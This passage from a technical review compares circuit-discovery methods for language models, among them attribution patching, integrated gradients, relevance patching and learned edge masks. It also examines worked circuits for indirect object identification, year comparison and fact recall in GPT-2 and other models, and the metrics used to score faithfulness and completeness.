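Each column again adds up to the score of the edge from the whole block to reader v. By the chain rule, each row adds up to the neuron's score. Rotating the stream would rotate w_j and g_v together, so the cell would not change. In neuron terms, the upper table describes two neurons that each promote the answer through one reader and suppress it through another. The lower table describes two neurons with opposite effects on the same readers.

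Even the row and column totals together don't determine the cells. For example, a table with +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row has the same totals as a table of zeros. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 408 readers (counting queries, keys and values separately), so its table has about 1.25 million cells but only 3,480 totals. The cells take little compute to calculate, because the three passes and the model's weights provide all the values needed.

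The relation also holds for averages over many prompts, provided the analyst averages before taking absolute values.

### Where straight lines fail

Real transformers are not linear, so the scores can be wrong. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that fills in the arguments of a Python function's documentation. The estimates accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they infer from this that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That inference is doubtful, because the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the exact and estimated effects have almost the same spread and the slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. The individual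 outliers they examined are better evidence that EAP can overestimate effects. As they moved an outlying edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric followed a curve that flattened out, so a straight line from the clean end overshot the measured effect.

EAP still did well at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, beating ACDC on two of the three tasks tested. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone, and the paper recommends this combination.

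The opposite error is more harmful for finding circuits, because it can leave out edges that matter. Suppose the metric is min(e, 1), where e is an edge's activation, which is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric is flat at e = 2, so its gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by taking the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs and averaging. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

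score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/n) Σ ∇_v m(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, n

Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted prompts, represented as vectors so that they can be blended. The paper uses n = 5. If e in the example grows in proportion to the blend, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, compared with a true effect of −1.

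Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. On the clean input, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and plain EAP scores every edge zero. Blended inputs don't have this problem. Because EAP-IG uses the same blends for every edge and unit, its scores are still row and column totals of one table.

A variant blends activations inside the model instead of the inputs. It needs n gradients for each layer, or 60 for GPT-2 small with n = 5. Blending the inputs needs fewer gradients, but Arora and colleagues point out that it adds an approximation. It multiplies the average gradient by the unit's total change, which is reasonable only if the unit changes at a fairly even rate along the path.

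Hanna and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits did not perform the task at all until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because the researchers delete any head with no incoming edges in the circuit, since it receives only corrupted input. Its outgoing edges are deleted too, which can leave other heads without input. These deletions removed every edge from EAP's selections of 100 and 200 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which was essential.

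EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks when both used the task's own metric, but it was not always close to exact patching. On indirect object identification, circuits from exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. EAP-IG's scores correlated with the measured effects at above 0.8 on every task, but over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer than EAP-IG's to the ranking from exact patching. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the first 50 edges, which do most to determine whether a small circuit works.

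### Relevance patching

Like attribution patching, relevance patching multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified model. *RelP* (2025) compares the two methods on 100 indirect object identification prompts in eight models. Relevance patching came closer to the effects of exact patching, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks.

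Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, apply it to individual MLP neurons. They run the real model on the prompt and then treat several of its quantities as constants during the backward pass:

- the factor by which normalisation rescales the stream
- the factor σ(x) in the MLP's activation function, x · σ(x)
- all the attention weights

They also apply a "half rule" wherever the model multiplies two activations, as in a gated MLP block. For a product a · b, activation times gradient gives each factor a score of a · b, so the scores add up to twice the product. The rule corrects this by halving each score. With these rules, the scores at each layer add up to the same total, and computing them takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the integrated gradients in their comparison.

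Holding attention weights constant makes the gradient at every query and key input exactly zero. A neuron or edge therefore gets credit for changing what a head copies but not for changing where it attends, which is a limitation for studying routing. This limitation follows from the rules and isn't a measured failure, and how much it matters presumably depends on the task.

### Learning the circuit as a mask

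Another approach is to search for the whole set of edges at once. The analyst gives each edge a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes its clean and corrupted signals accordingly:

v_in = Σ [s_uv × z_u + (1 − s_uv) × z′_u]

Training adjusts only the mask's numbers, one per edge, and leaves the model's weights fixed. It rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises the sum of the numbers, which pushes most of them towards 0. After training, the analyst rounds each number to 0 or 1 and keeps the edges with a 1. Masks on components or neurons work the same way. Because training adjusts all the numbers together, it can keep one of two edges that back each other up, whereas noising one edge at a time would miss both.

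*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies a method of this kind, Edge Pruning, to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, using 32 H100 GPUs. The paper says that methods like EAP are faster on small datasets, and suggests running one of them first to shorten the list of edges. It also warns that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. This concern applies to a mask optimised to match those outputs. Hanna and colleagues (2025) preferred methods that estimate each edge's effect, and stopped at 8 billion parameters, which they describe as the limit for current techniques because of memory and computation.

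| Method | Result | Cost per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Measured effect of each unit or edge | 156 runs (components), 32,491 (edges) or 36,864 (MLP neurons) |
| ACDC | A circuit | About 32,491 runs for each threshold |
| EAP | Estimates for all edges or units | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Estimates for all edges or units | 5 gradients |
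| EAP-IG, blended activations | Estimates for all edges or units | 60 gradients |
| Relevance patching | Estimates for all units or edges | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| Learned mask | A circuit | A training run |

### How the methods rank, and why the rankings conflict

MIB is the broadest comparison of these methods. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. They plot faithfulness against size and measure the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so a score of 0 is perfect. The table shows some of their results.

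| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
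| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |

EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average score over all eleven combinations of model and task, at 0.068, but plain EAP is close behind at 0.075. Nodes score badly partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues also tested information flow routes, a method that involves no intervention and keeps an edge when the sender's output closely resembles the reader's input. It usually beat random edges but did worse than the attribution methods.

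Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5 and also did badly on a model trained to contain a known circuit. On the second model, methods were scored by how often a true circuit edge outranked another edge. Exact patching scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for EAP-IG with blended activations. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and even an exact measurement of one edge's effect may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

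Later entries have improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, found that two strategies worked particularly well: combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Their success suggests that noise in the scores is a large part of the problem. Arora and colleagues report that relevance patching is the best attribution method on MIB.

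EAP-IG did much worse in tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues. The task was to copy the token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They cut off EAP-IG's ranking of edges so that its circuits were the same size as their ACDC circuits. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. They attribute EAP-IG's poor results to the way it ranks edges one by one, which can select disconnected pieces that don't form a working circuit.

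Both results can be right, because the two studies measure different things. MIB's main comparison doesn't include ACDC, so EAP-IG's place there doesn't show how the two compare. MIB's score also gives little weight to small circuits. The score is based on an area measured over a range of circuit sizes, and circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of that range. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 5%, and worked perfectly from 10% on, would score about 0.075, the same as EAP's average. The ACDC circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to choose their thresholds had between 2.6% and 9.4% of the edges in these larger models, which is roughly the range where a failure would hardly affect MIB's score. This can't explain everything, since a score as low as EAP-IG's 0.02 on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 rules out a failure of that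 size.

MIB and the copying task also differ in what counts as success. MIB compares the logits of two answers, the correct one and the one that fits the corrupted prompt. A circuit can preserve the gap between them even when a third token has the highest logit. In the copying task that would be a wrong answer, because the correct token must have the highest logit in the model's entire vocabulary.

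Ranking edges by absolute score, a common practice, also causes problems for small circuits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports faithfulness below zero for some of the smallest EAP-IG circuits, and suggests this happens because edges with large negative effects were added before the edges that counteract them. Ranking by signed score would avoid this, but Hanna and colleagues (2024) use absolute values because a signed ranking would drop components that work against the correct answer, even though they are part of the mechanism.

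Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributes. Running ACDC on MIB's tasks, or plotting EAP-IG's accuracy on the copying task at every circuit size, would help separate their effects.

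## What did connections and neurons each explain in circuits worked out in detail?

Attribution scores and searches return lists of edges or units. To explain a behaviour, researchers also have to find out what each part does. They have done this in detail for indirect object identification and the Greater-Than task, and less completely for the recall of facts.

### Finding the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* used prompts such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name (here *Mary*) a higher logit than the repeated name (*John*) 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, possibly because it counts an answer as right only if no other token scores higher.

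A simple rule solves the task: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The paper traces this rule to 26 attention heads. It numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

Working backwards from the output, the researchers first found three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which they called name mover heads, that directly raise *Mary* relative to *John*. At the final *to*, these heads put 59% of their attention on *Mary* on average, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens over 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head.

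A name mover would copy *John* just as readily, so something has to direct its attention to *Mary*. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, *John*). When the researchers corrupted only what these four heads send to those queries, the name movers shifted their attention from *Mary* towards the first *John*. The researchers did not run this test on the name movers' keys and values, arguing that the value matrices simply copy and that *Mary* comes too early in the sentence for the keys there to hold much information about the task.

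The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second *John*, yet they change how much attention the first one gets. Information about the first *John* must therefore have already reached the second. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two pairs of heads that move it there. One pair attends from the second *John* directly to the first, and the other attends from the second *John* to *went*, the word after the first. The heads in this other pair are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They can locate *went* because two further heads have already copied information about *John* to that position, where it enters the induction heads' keys.

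| Heads | Act at | Attend mainly to | Send their output to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) | *went* | first *John* | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0) | second *John* | first *John* | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | second *John* | *went* | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | *to* | second *John* | queries of the name movers |
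| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | *to* | *Mary* | logits |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | *to* | *Mary* | logits, lowering *Mary* |

Three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) affect the S-inhibition heads' keys at the second *John*, and eight backup heads bring the circuit's total to 26 heads. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

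A ranked list of heads could include both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, because corrupting either group lowers the score. It would not show that the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, since a head that directly lowered the logit of *John* could have the same total effect. A list of MLP neurons would leave out the transfers between positions.

The wiring diagram is also incomplete, because it contains no MLP blocks. Replacing the output of any one block after the first with its average did little harm. Replacing all of those outputs at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means *John* had a higher logit than *Mary*. Testing the blocks only one at a time would have suggested that they hardly matter. The paper does not establish what they do.

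### Does the signal carry a name or a position?

The connections show that the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the first *John*, but not how. Their signal could contain the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Both would give the same edge effects, because the ordinary corrupted prompt, with three unrelated names, removes both kinds of information.

To separate them, the researchers changed the prompt in other ways and patched only the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the changed prompt into the original run. Using unrelated names in the same pattern (*When Anna and Tom went …, Tom gave …*) keeps the position of the repeated name but not the name itself. Swapping the first two names (*When John and Mary went …, John gave …*) keeps the repeated name but inverts its position. Making *Mary* the giver inverts both. Combining these changes gave six conditions.

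| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The paper summarises these logit differences as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where position is 1 or −1, and name is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The heads therefore carry both signals, but position counts for more than twice as much. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by about 0.28 on average, which suggests a slight preference for *Mary* that depends on neither signal.

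The same technique showed that the position signal starts in the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads from prompts with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the prompts instead had a different name in the same positions, the figure was under 8%. The name signal presumably comes from the stream at the second *John*, which holds the name from the start. Adding words before the sentence didn't change the effect, so the position signal doesn't depend on absolute position. The researchers expect it to encode the distance between the two mentions of *John*, but did not establish how.

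### Heads that take over when others fail

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The paper selects the eight with the largest direct effects after the knockout and calls them backup name movers, though only four closely resemble the originals. Part of the compensation came from the negative name movers, which became less negative, and one of them (10.7) began to favour *Mary*. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may have made the model robust in this way, but they did not test the idea.

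Both edge-based and unit-based analyses can miss backup heads. Their direct connections to the output have little effect in the intact model, so they scored low in path patching until the name movers were removed.

They also make it hard to show that a circuit is complete. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside its 26 heads was replaced by averages. That test leaves every connection between the chosen heads in place, so it checks the choice of heads but not the specific connections between them. The evidence for those connections comes from separate path patching experiments. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without backups or negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score. To look for missing parts, the researchers removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the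 model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, while the smaller one did not. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

One prediction based on the wiring did prove correct. If the model works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of *Mary* should make it favor the wrong name, *John*, more often. Adding a sentence such as *Mary had a good day* made the model favor *John* 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence mentioned *John* instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

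### Comparing years

The Greater-Than task requires the model to produce something new, rather than select an indirect object already in the prompt. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*. For this example, they scored the model by the total probability of two-digit endings above 32 minus the total probability of the rest. The average score across prompts was 81.7%. Their corrupted prompts changed the start year to one ending in 01. A component that receives this input promotes years after 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

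Path patching into the logits identified the last four MLP blocks (8 to 11, counting from zero) and head 9.1. An MLP block at the end of the prompt has no direct access to the start year, so the researchers looked for attention heads that affect the logits through these blocks. Block 9 relied on head 9.1, and block 8 relied on six other heads. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the start year.

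The researchers then gave the original prompt only to the paths in this circuit and the 01 prompt to all the others. The circuit scored 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When they swapped the two inputs, the score was −36.6%. This experiment tests the connections as well as the components, whereas the knockout test for the indirect object circuit tested only the components.

Path patching also distinguished two roles that a list of important blocks would not. Corrupting block 8's direct connection to the output lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its influence through later blocks lowered it by 39%. For block 10, the drops were 56% and 16%. This suggests that block 8 mostly prepares information for later blocks, while block 10 mostly affects the output directly.

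The researchers examined what the connections carry with the logit lens, which multiplies each component's output by the matrix that turns the final state of the stream into logits. For the attention heads, the token with the highest value was the start year itself, *32*, which would be a wrong answer. Blocks 9 and 10 promote the years after 32, and block 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. The edges thus show where the comparison happens and what goes into it, but not how a block turns *32* into a preference for larger numbers.

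The researchers path patched the direct contribution to the logits from each of the 3,072 neurons in block 10. Most had almost no effect. Ranking the neurons this way combines the neuron-based and edge-based descriptions, because it measures each neuron's effect only through the connection from block 10 to the output.

If s is the start year and y a possible end year, neuron j adds to the logit of y the amount

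h_j(s) × c_j(y)

where h_j(s) is the neuron's activity and c_j(y) is a fixed number that depends only on the model's weights. (The formula leaves out the final normalisation. The researchers repeated the analysis with direct patching, and only the scale of the results changed.) The activity can make the profile c_j stronger, weaker or negative, but it can't change its shape. No single neuron can therefore move the cutoff from 32 to 60 when the start year changes.

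An exact cutoff for every start year from 02 to 98 would take at least 97 neurons, and a smaller group can only approximate it. The exact cutoffs form a table with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year, with a 1 where the end year is later and a 0 elsewhere. The table's 97 rows are linearly independent. Each neuron contributes a table whose rows are all multiples of the same row, so n neurons can produce at most n linearly independent rows.

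The measurements fit this argument. Each of the ten most important neurons in block 10 affects the years differently. For example, one always promotes later years, and another pushes all years down when the start year is near the end of the century. In this case, the neurons explain the behavior through their sum, which gives a rough greater-than pattern for the top ten and a clearer one for the top 100 or 200.

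It remains unclear how the neurons get their activities. When the researchers plotted the input to block 8 in two dimensions, the points lay in order of start year, as did the outputs of a relevant head. Removing those dimensions hardly affected performance, but removing everything about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. The model encodes the years in order, which is a plausible basis for the comparison, but these results don't show that the comparison depends on that order.

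The same connections also explain some of the model's mistakes. Asked to continue *The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17*, the model still predicts years after 32, and path patching shows that it uses the same circuit. For *1732 is smaller than 17*, where the circuit would give a correct answer, the model repeats 32 and uses different heads and blocks. The circuit's presence in several tasks doesn't prove that it computes a general rule, because the MLP blocks could hold a memorised list of later years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues (2023) place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. A graph of whole blocks can't resolve this because it leaves out the neurons inside them.

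### Recalling facts

To complete *The capital of Ireland is*, a model needs information that isn't in the prompt. That information has to be somewhere in the weights (storage), the model has to bring it to the position of the answer (retrieval), and something there has to raise the probability of *Dublin* (expression). Researchers have often described evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

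Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. They examined only neurons at the blank. The score of a neuron with normal activity w is

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

where P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activity is set to a. They estimated the integral from 20 gradients. The second equality is ordinary calculus, and it means that the score equals the drop in probability from ablating the neuron to zero. They kept neurons that scored highly across differently worded prompts for the same fact, and adjusted the threshold to leave two to five neurons per fact on average.

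Each fact had 4.13 selected neurons on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. This is weak evidence on its own, because the neurons were selected for this effect. Doubling their activity, which the selection didn't test, raised the probability by 31%. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen for their high activity had almost no effect. The selected neurons were also more active on web texts that mentioned both halves of a fact than on texts that mentioned only the first.

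Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts. In each selected neuron's row of output weights, they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the top prediction 34.4% of the time, but never when they edited random neurons instead. However, this edit writes the new word almost directly into the output, so it could work for any neuron active at the blank, even one that had not stored the fact. Since all the measurements come from the position where the answer appears, they mainly concern how the model expresses a fact. Hanna and colleagues (2025) object more generally that interventions of this kind can show that units are necessary, but not that they are sufficient or that none are missing.

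Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular words *this* and *that* and another for the plural *these* and *those*. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of *two*, *both* and *several*, which the search had not included. But it lowered the probability of *scattered* too, which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, which only approximately matches a rule of grammar. Suppression reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural.

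Niu and colleagues also tested Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites the weights of a middle-layer MLP block. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed *The capital of Canada is* with *Rome*, but it still continued a sentence about Rome with *the capital of Italy*. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The tests show that the edit didn't alter one central record that the model uses for every question about a fact. But the weights could still store facts, because a model could store each direction or wording of a fact separately, and an edit to one copy would fail the same tests.

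*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that also process images. Its causal tests measure how far changing the neurons suppresses the target knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact, so they again mostly concern the expression of knowledge.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models retrieve facts. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that the model answered correctly. For the prompt *Beats Music is owned by*, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier words in a window of consecutive layers. This cuts the direct route from those words to the last position in every head of those layers, and the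 heads redistribute their attention among the remaining words.

Blocking attention to the subject (*Beats Music*) in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject, and this held for different word orders.

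To see what the subject position contains, they then converted the state of the residual stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary items and compared the top 50 with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share that matched rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For *Iron Man*, the list included *Marvel*, *Avenger* and *Stark*. Setting the outputs of attention or MLP blocks at this position to zero showed that early MLP blocks supplied most of these associations.

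This is better evidence about storage than measurements at the blank, because it concerns the point where the information first appears. But the measure counts general associations, not particular facts, and setting ten consecutive blocks to zero gives later layers very unusual input. The method also works on whole blocks, so it doesn't identify neurons. In about 70% of cases, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer from the subject position, and these heads' weights often contained mappings from subjects to attributes. Storage therefore isn't confined to MLP neurons, and a head that retrieves a fact may also supply part of it.

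The roles of attention and MLP blocks also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP blocks in recalling facts in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more than MLP blocks in Qwen-based models.

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put attention heads and MLP blocks into one graph. They ran the ACDC algorithm on GPT-2 medium with zero ablation and scored each edge by how much removing it lowered the log probability of the right answer. They built each circuit from facts for which the model ranked the right answer among its ten most likely tokens, then tested the circuit on other facts by the same standard.

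| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to find it | Full model, other facts | Circuit, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark to country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country to capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of 14 relations | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the other facts. The researchers suggest that some circuits outperform the full model because other components add noise. The scores don't distinguish this from another possible explanation, which is that a circuit responds to *The official language of* by promoting common languages in general. Such a circuit would often have the right language in its top ten without retrieving anything about the country.

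For the prompt *The official language of France is*, head 14.13 attends to the words that express the relation and promotes tokens such as *language*, while head 14.7 attends to *France*. Both send their output to MLP block 17, after which *French* is the top prediction. As with the name and position signals, the edge alone doesn't show what head 14.7 sends to the block. The head could pass on *France* for the block to convert into *French*, or it could extract *French* itself. The researchers favour extraction, because the head's output already promotes *French* and the probability of *France* at the last position stays close to zero in every layer. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the stream could still represent France in a direction that doesn't raise the probability of the word *France*.

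The routes also help explain what edits do. After a ROME edit that made *Intel* the answer to a question about a controller, a later head that had been copying *controller* from the subject position copied *Intel* instead. The edit changed the information at that position but not the head that retrieved it. This would account for the one-way edits that Niu and colleagues found, since an edit that takes effect at *Canada* has no effect when the prompt mentions only *Rome*.

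Retrieval can also fail. GPT-2 medium gave a wrong answer when asked for the currency of Malaysia. Yao and colleagues found that both *Ringgit* and *Malaysian* had gained support by layer 15, where an attention head then selected *Malaysian*. This is a single example, and the researchers didn't correct the error by intervening on that head, but a list of neurons active for *Ringgit* would not have shown the head's role in the error.

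### Where the answer comes from

Connections explain most when the model has to select and copy an answer already in the prompt, as with *Mary*, while neurons explain most when it has to transform an input that one position already holds, as with *32* and the years after it. Recalling a fact takes both steps, so the useful description depends on whether the question is how the model retrieves *French* or why *French* can be retrieved from *France*.

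The researchers' choices also affected whether the explanation came from connections or neurons. *Interpretability in the Wild* left the MLP blocks untouched throughout its main analysis, although the model fails the task without them, so that analysis could not show what individual neurons contributed. The search for knowledge neurons examined only MLP neurons at the blank, so it could not have found a route from the subject. Only the work on Greater-Than used the same method, path patching, on heads, blocks and single neurons, so its account of what connections and neurons each explain is the best supported of the three.

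## How can circuits of different grain be compared fairly?

The scores of 87% for the indirect object circuit and 89% for the Greater-Than circuit are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a test of the chosen heads alone and the second from a test that also covers their connections. Comparing a circuit of edges with a circuit of neurons is even harder, because there is no single way to measure their sizes.

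### Scoring what a circuit keeps

Hanna and colleagues use normalised faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's score on the task, m_C is the score when everything outside the circuit carries corrupted values, and m_∅ is the score when the whole model carries them. An F of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and an F of 1 means it matches the full model. As a circuit grows, F usually rises quickly and then approaches 1 slowly, so they accept the smallest circuit that reaches an F of 0.85.

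The score of an empty circuit depends on the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8b for naming an athlete's sport, with three possible answers. When all activations were replaced with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they were replaced with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations favour the other sport. If the full model is always right, a circuit that is right a third of the time has an F of 0 under the first ablation and 0.33 under the second. The 87% for the indirect object circuit is m_C / m, without the empty circuit's score subtracted.

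F can also exceed 1. Hanna and colleagues interpret an F below 1 as a sign that the circuit lacks edges that help the model perform the task, and an F above 1 as a sign that it lacks edges that hinder performance. For example, a circuit without the negative name movers can favour *Mary* more strongly than the full model does. So a circuit with an F of 1.3 isn't a better account of the model than one with an F of 0.9. Even an F of 1 doesn't rule out missing edges, because the effects of leaving out helpful and harmful edges can cancel out.

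Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use faithfulness either to find parts that improve performance or to find all parts with a strong effect. MIB therefore has two scores, both based on the curve of F against circuit size. The circuit-model distance (CMD), the score reported so far, is the area between the curve and the line F = 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so circuits that outperform the model raise it. EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, which amounts to an average F of 3.2 over all circuit sizes.

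The two scores can rank edges and nodes in opposite orders, as they do for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on edges, blended inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |

The columns describe different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues select units by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

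*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components, because these components have high absolute scores and so enter the circuit, where they lower F. This is mainly a problem for small circuits, since harmful components pull F below 1 only when the helpful components that outweigh them are missing. A circuit that matches the full model needs the harmful components too.

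The score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 138%. The original score for the indirect object circuit used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. They also found that the circuit's score varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still differ from it on many individual prompts.

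The term "faithfulness" can cause confusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues use it for the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, so in their paper the best value is 0.

### Completeness

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is enough for the task. Completeness tests whether the rest of the model can still do the task without it. Arora and colleagues calculate it by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else:

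completeness = (m_rest − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. In the earlier example y = max(b, c), where b and c both equal x, a circuit containing only b has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, a bad score, because the circuit is missing c, which still produces the right output when b is ablated.

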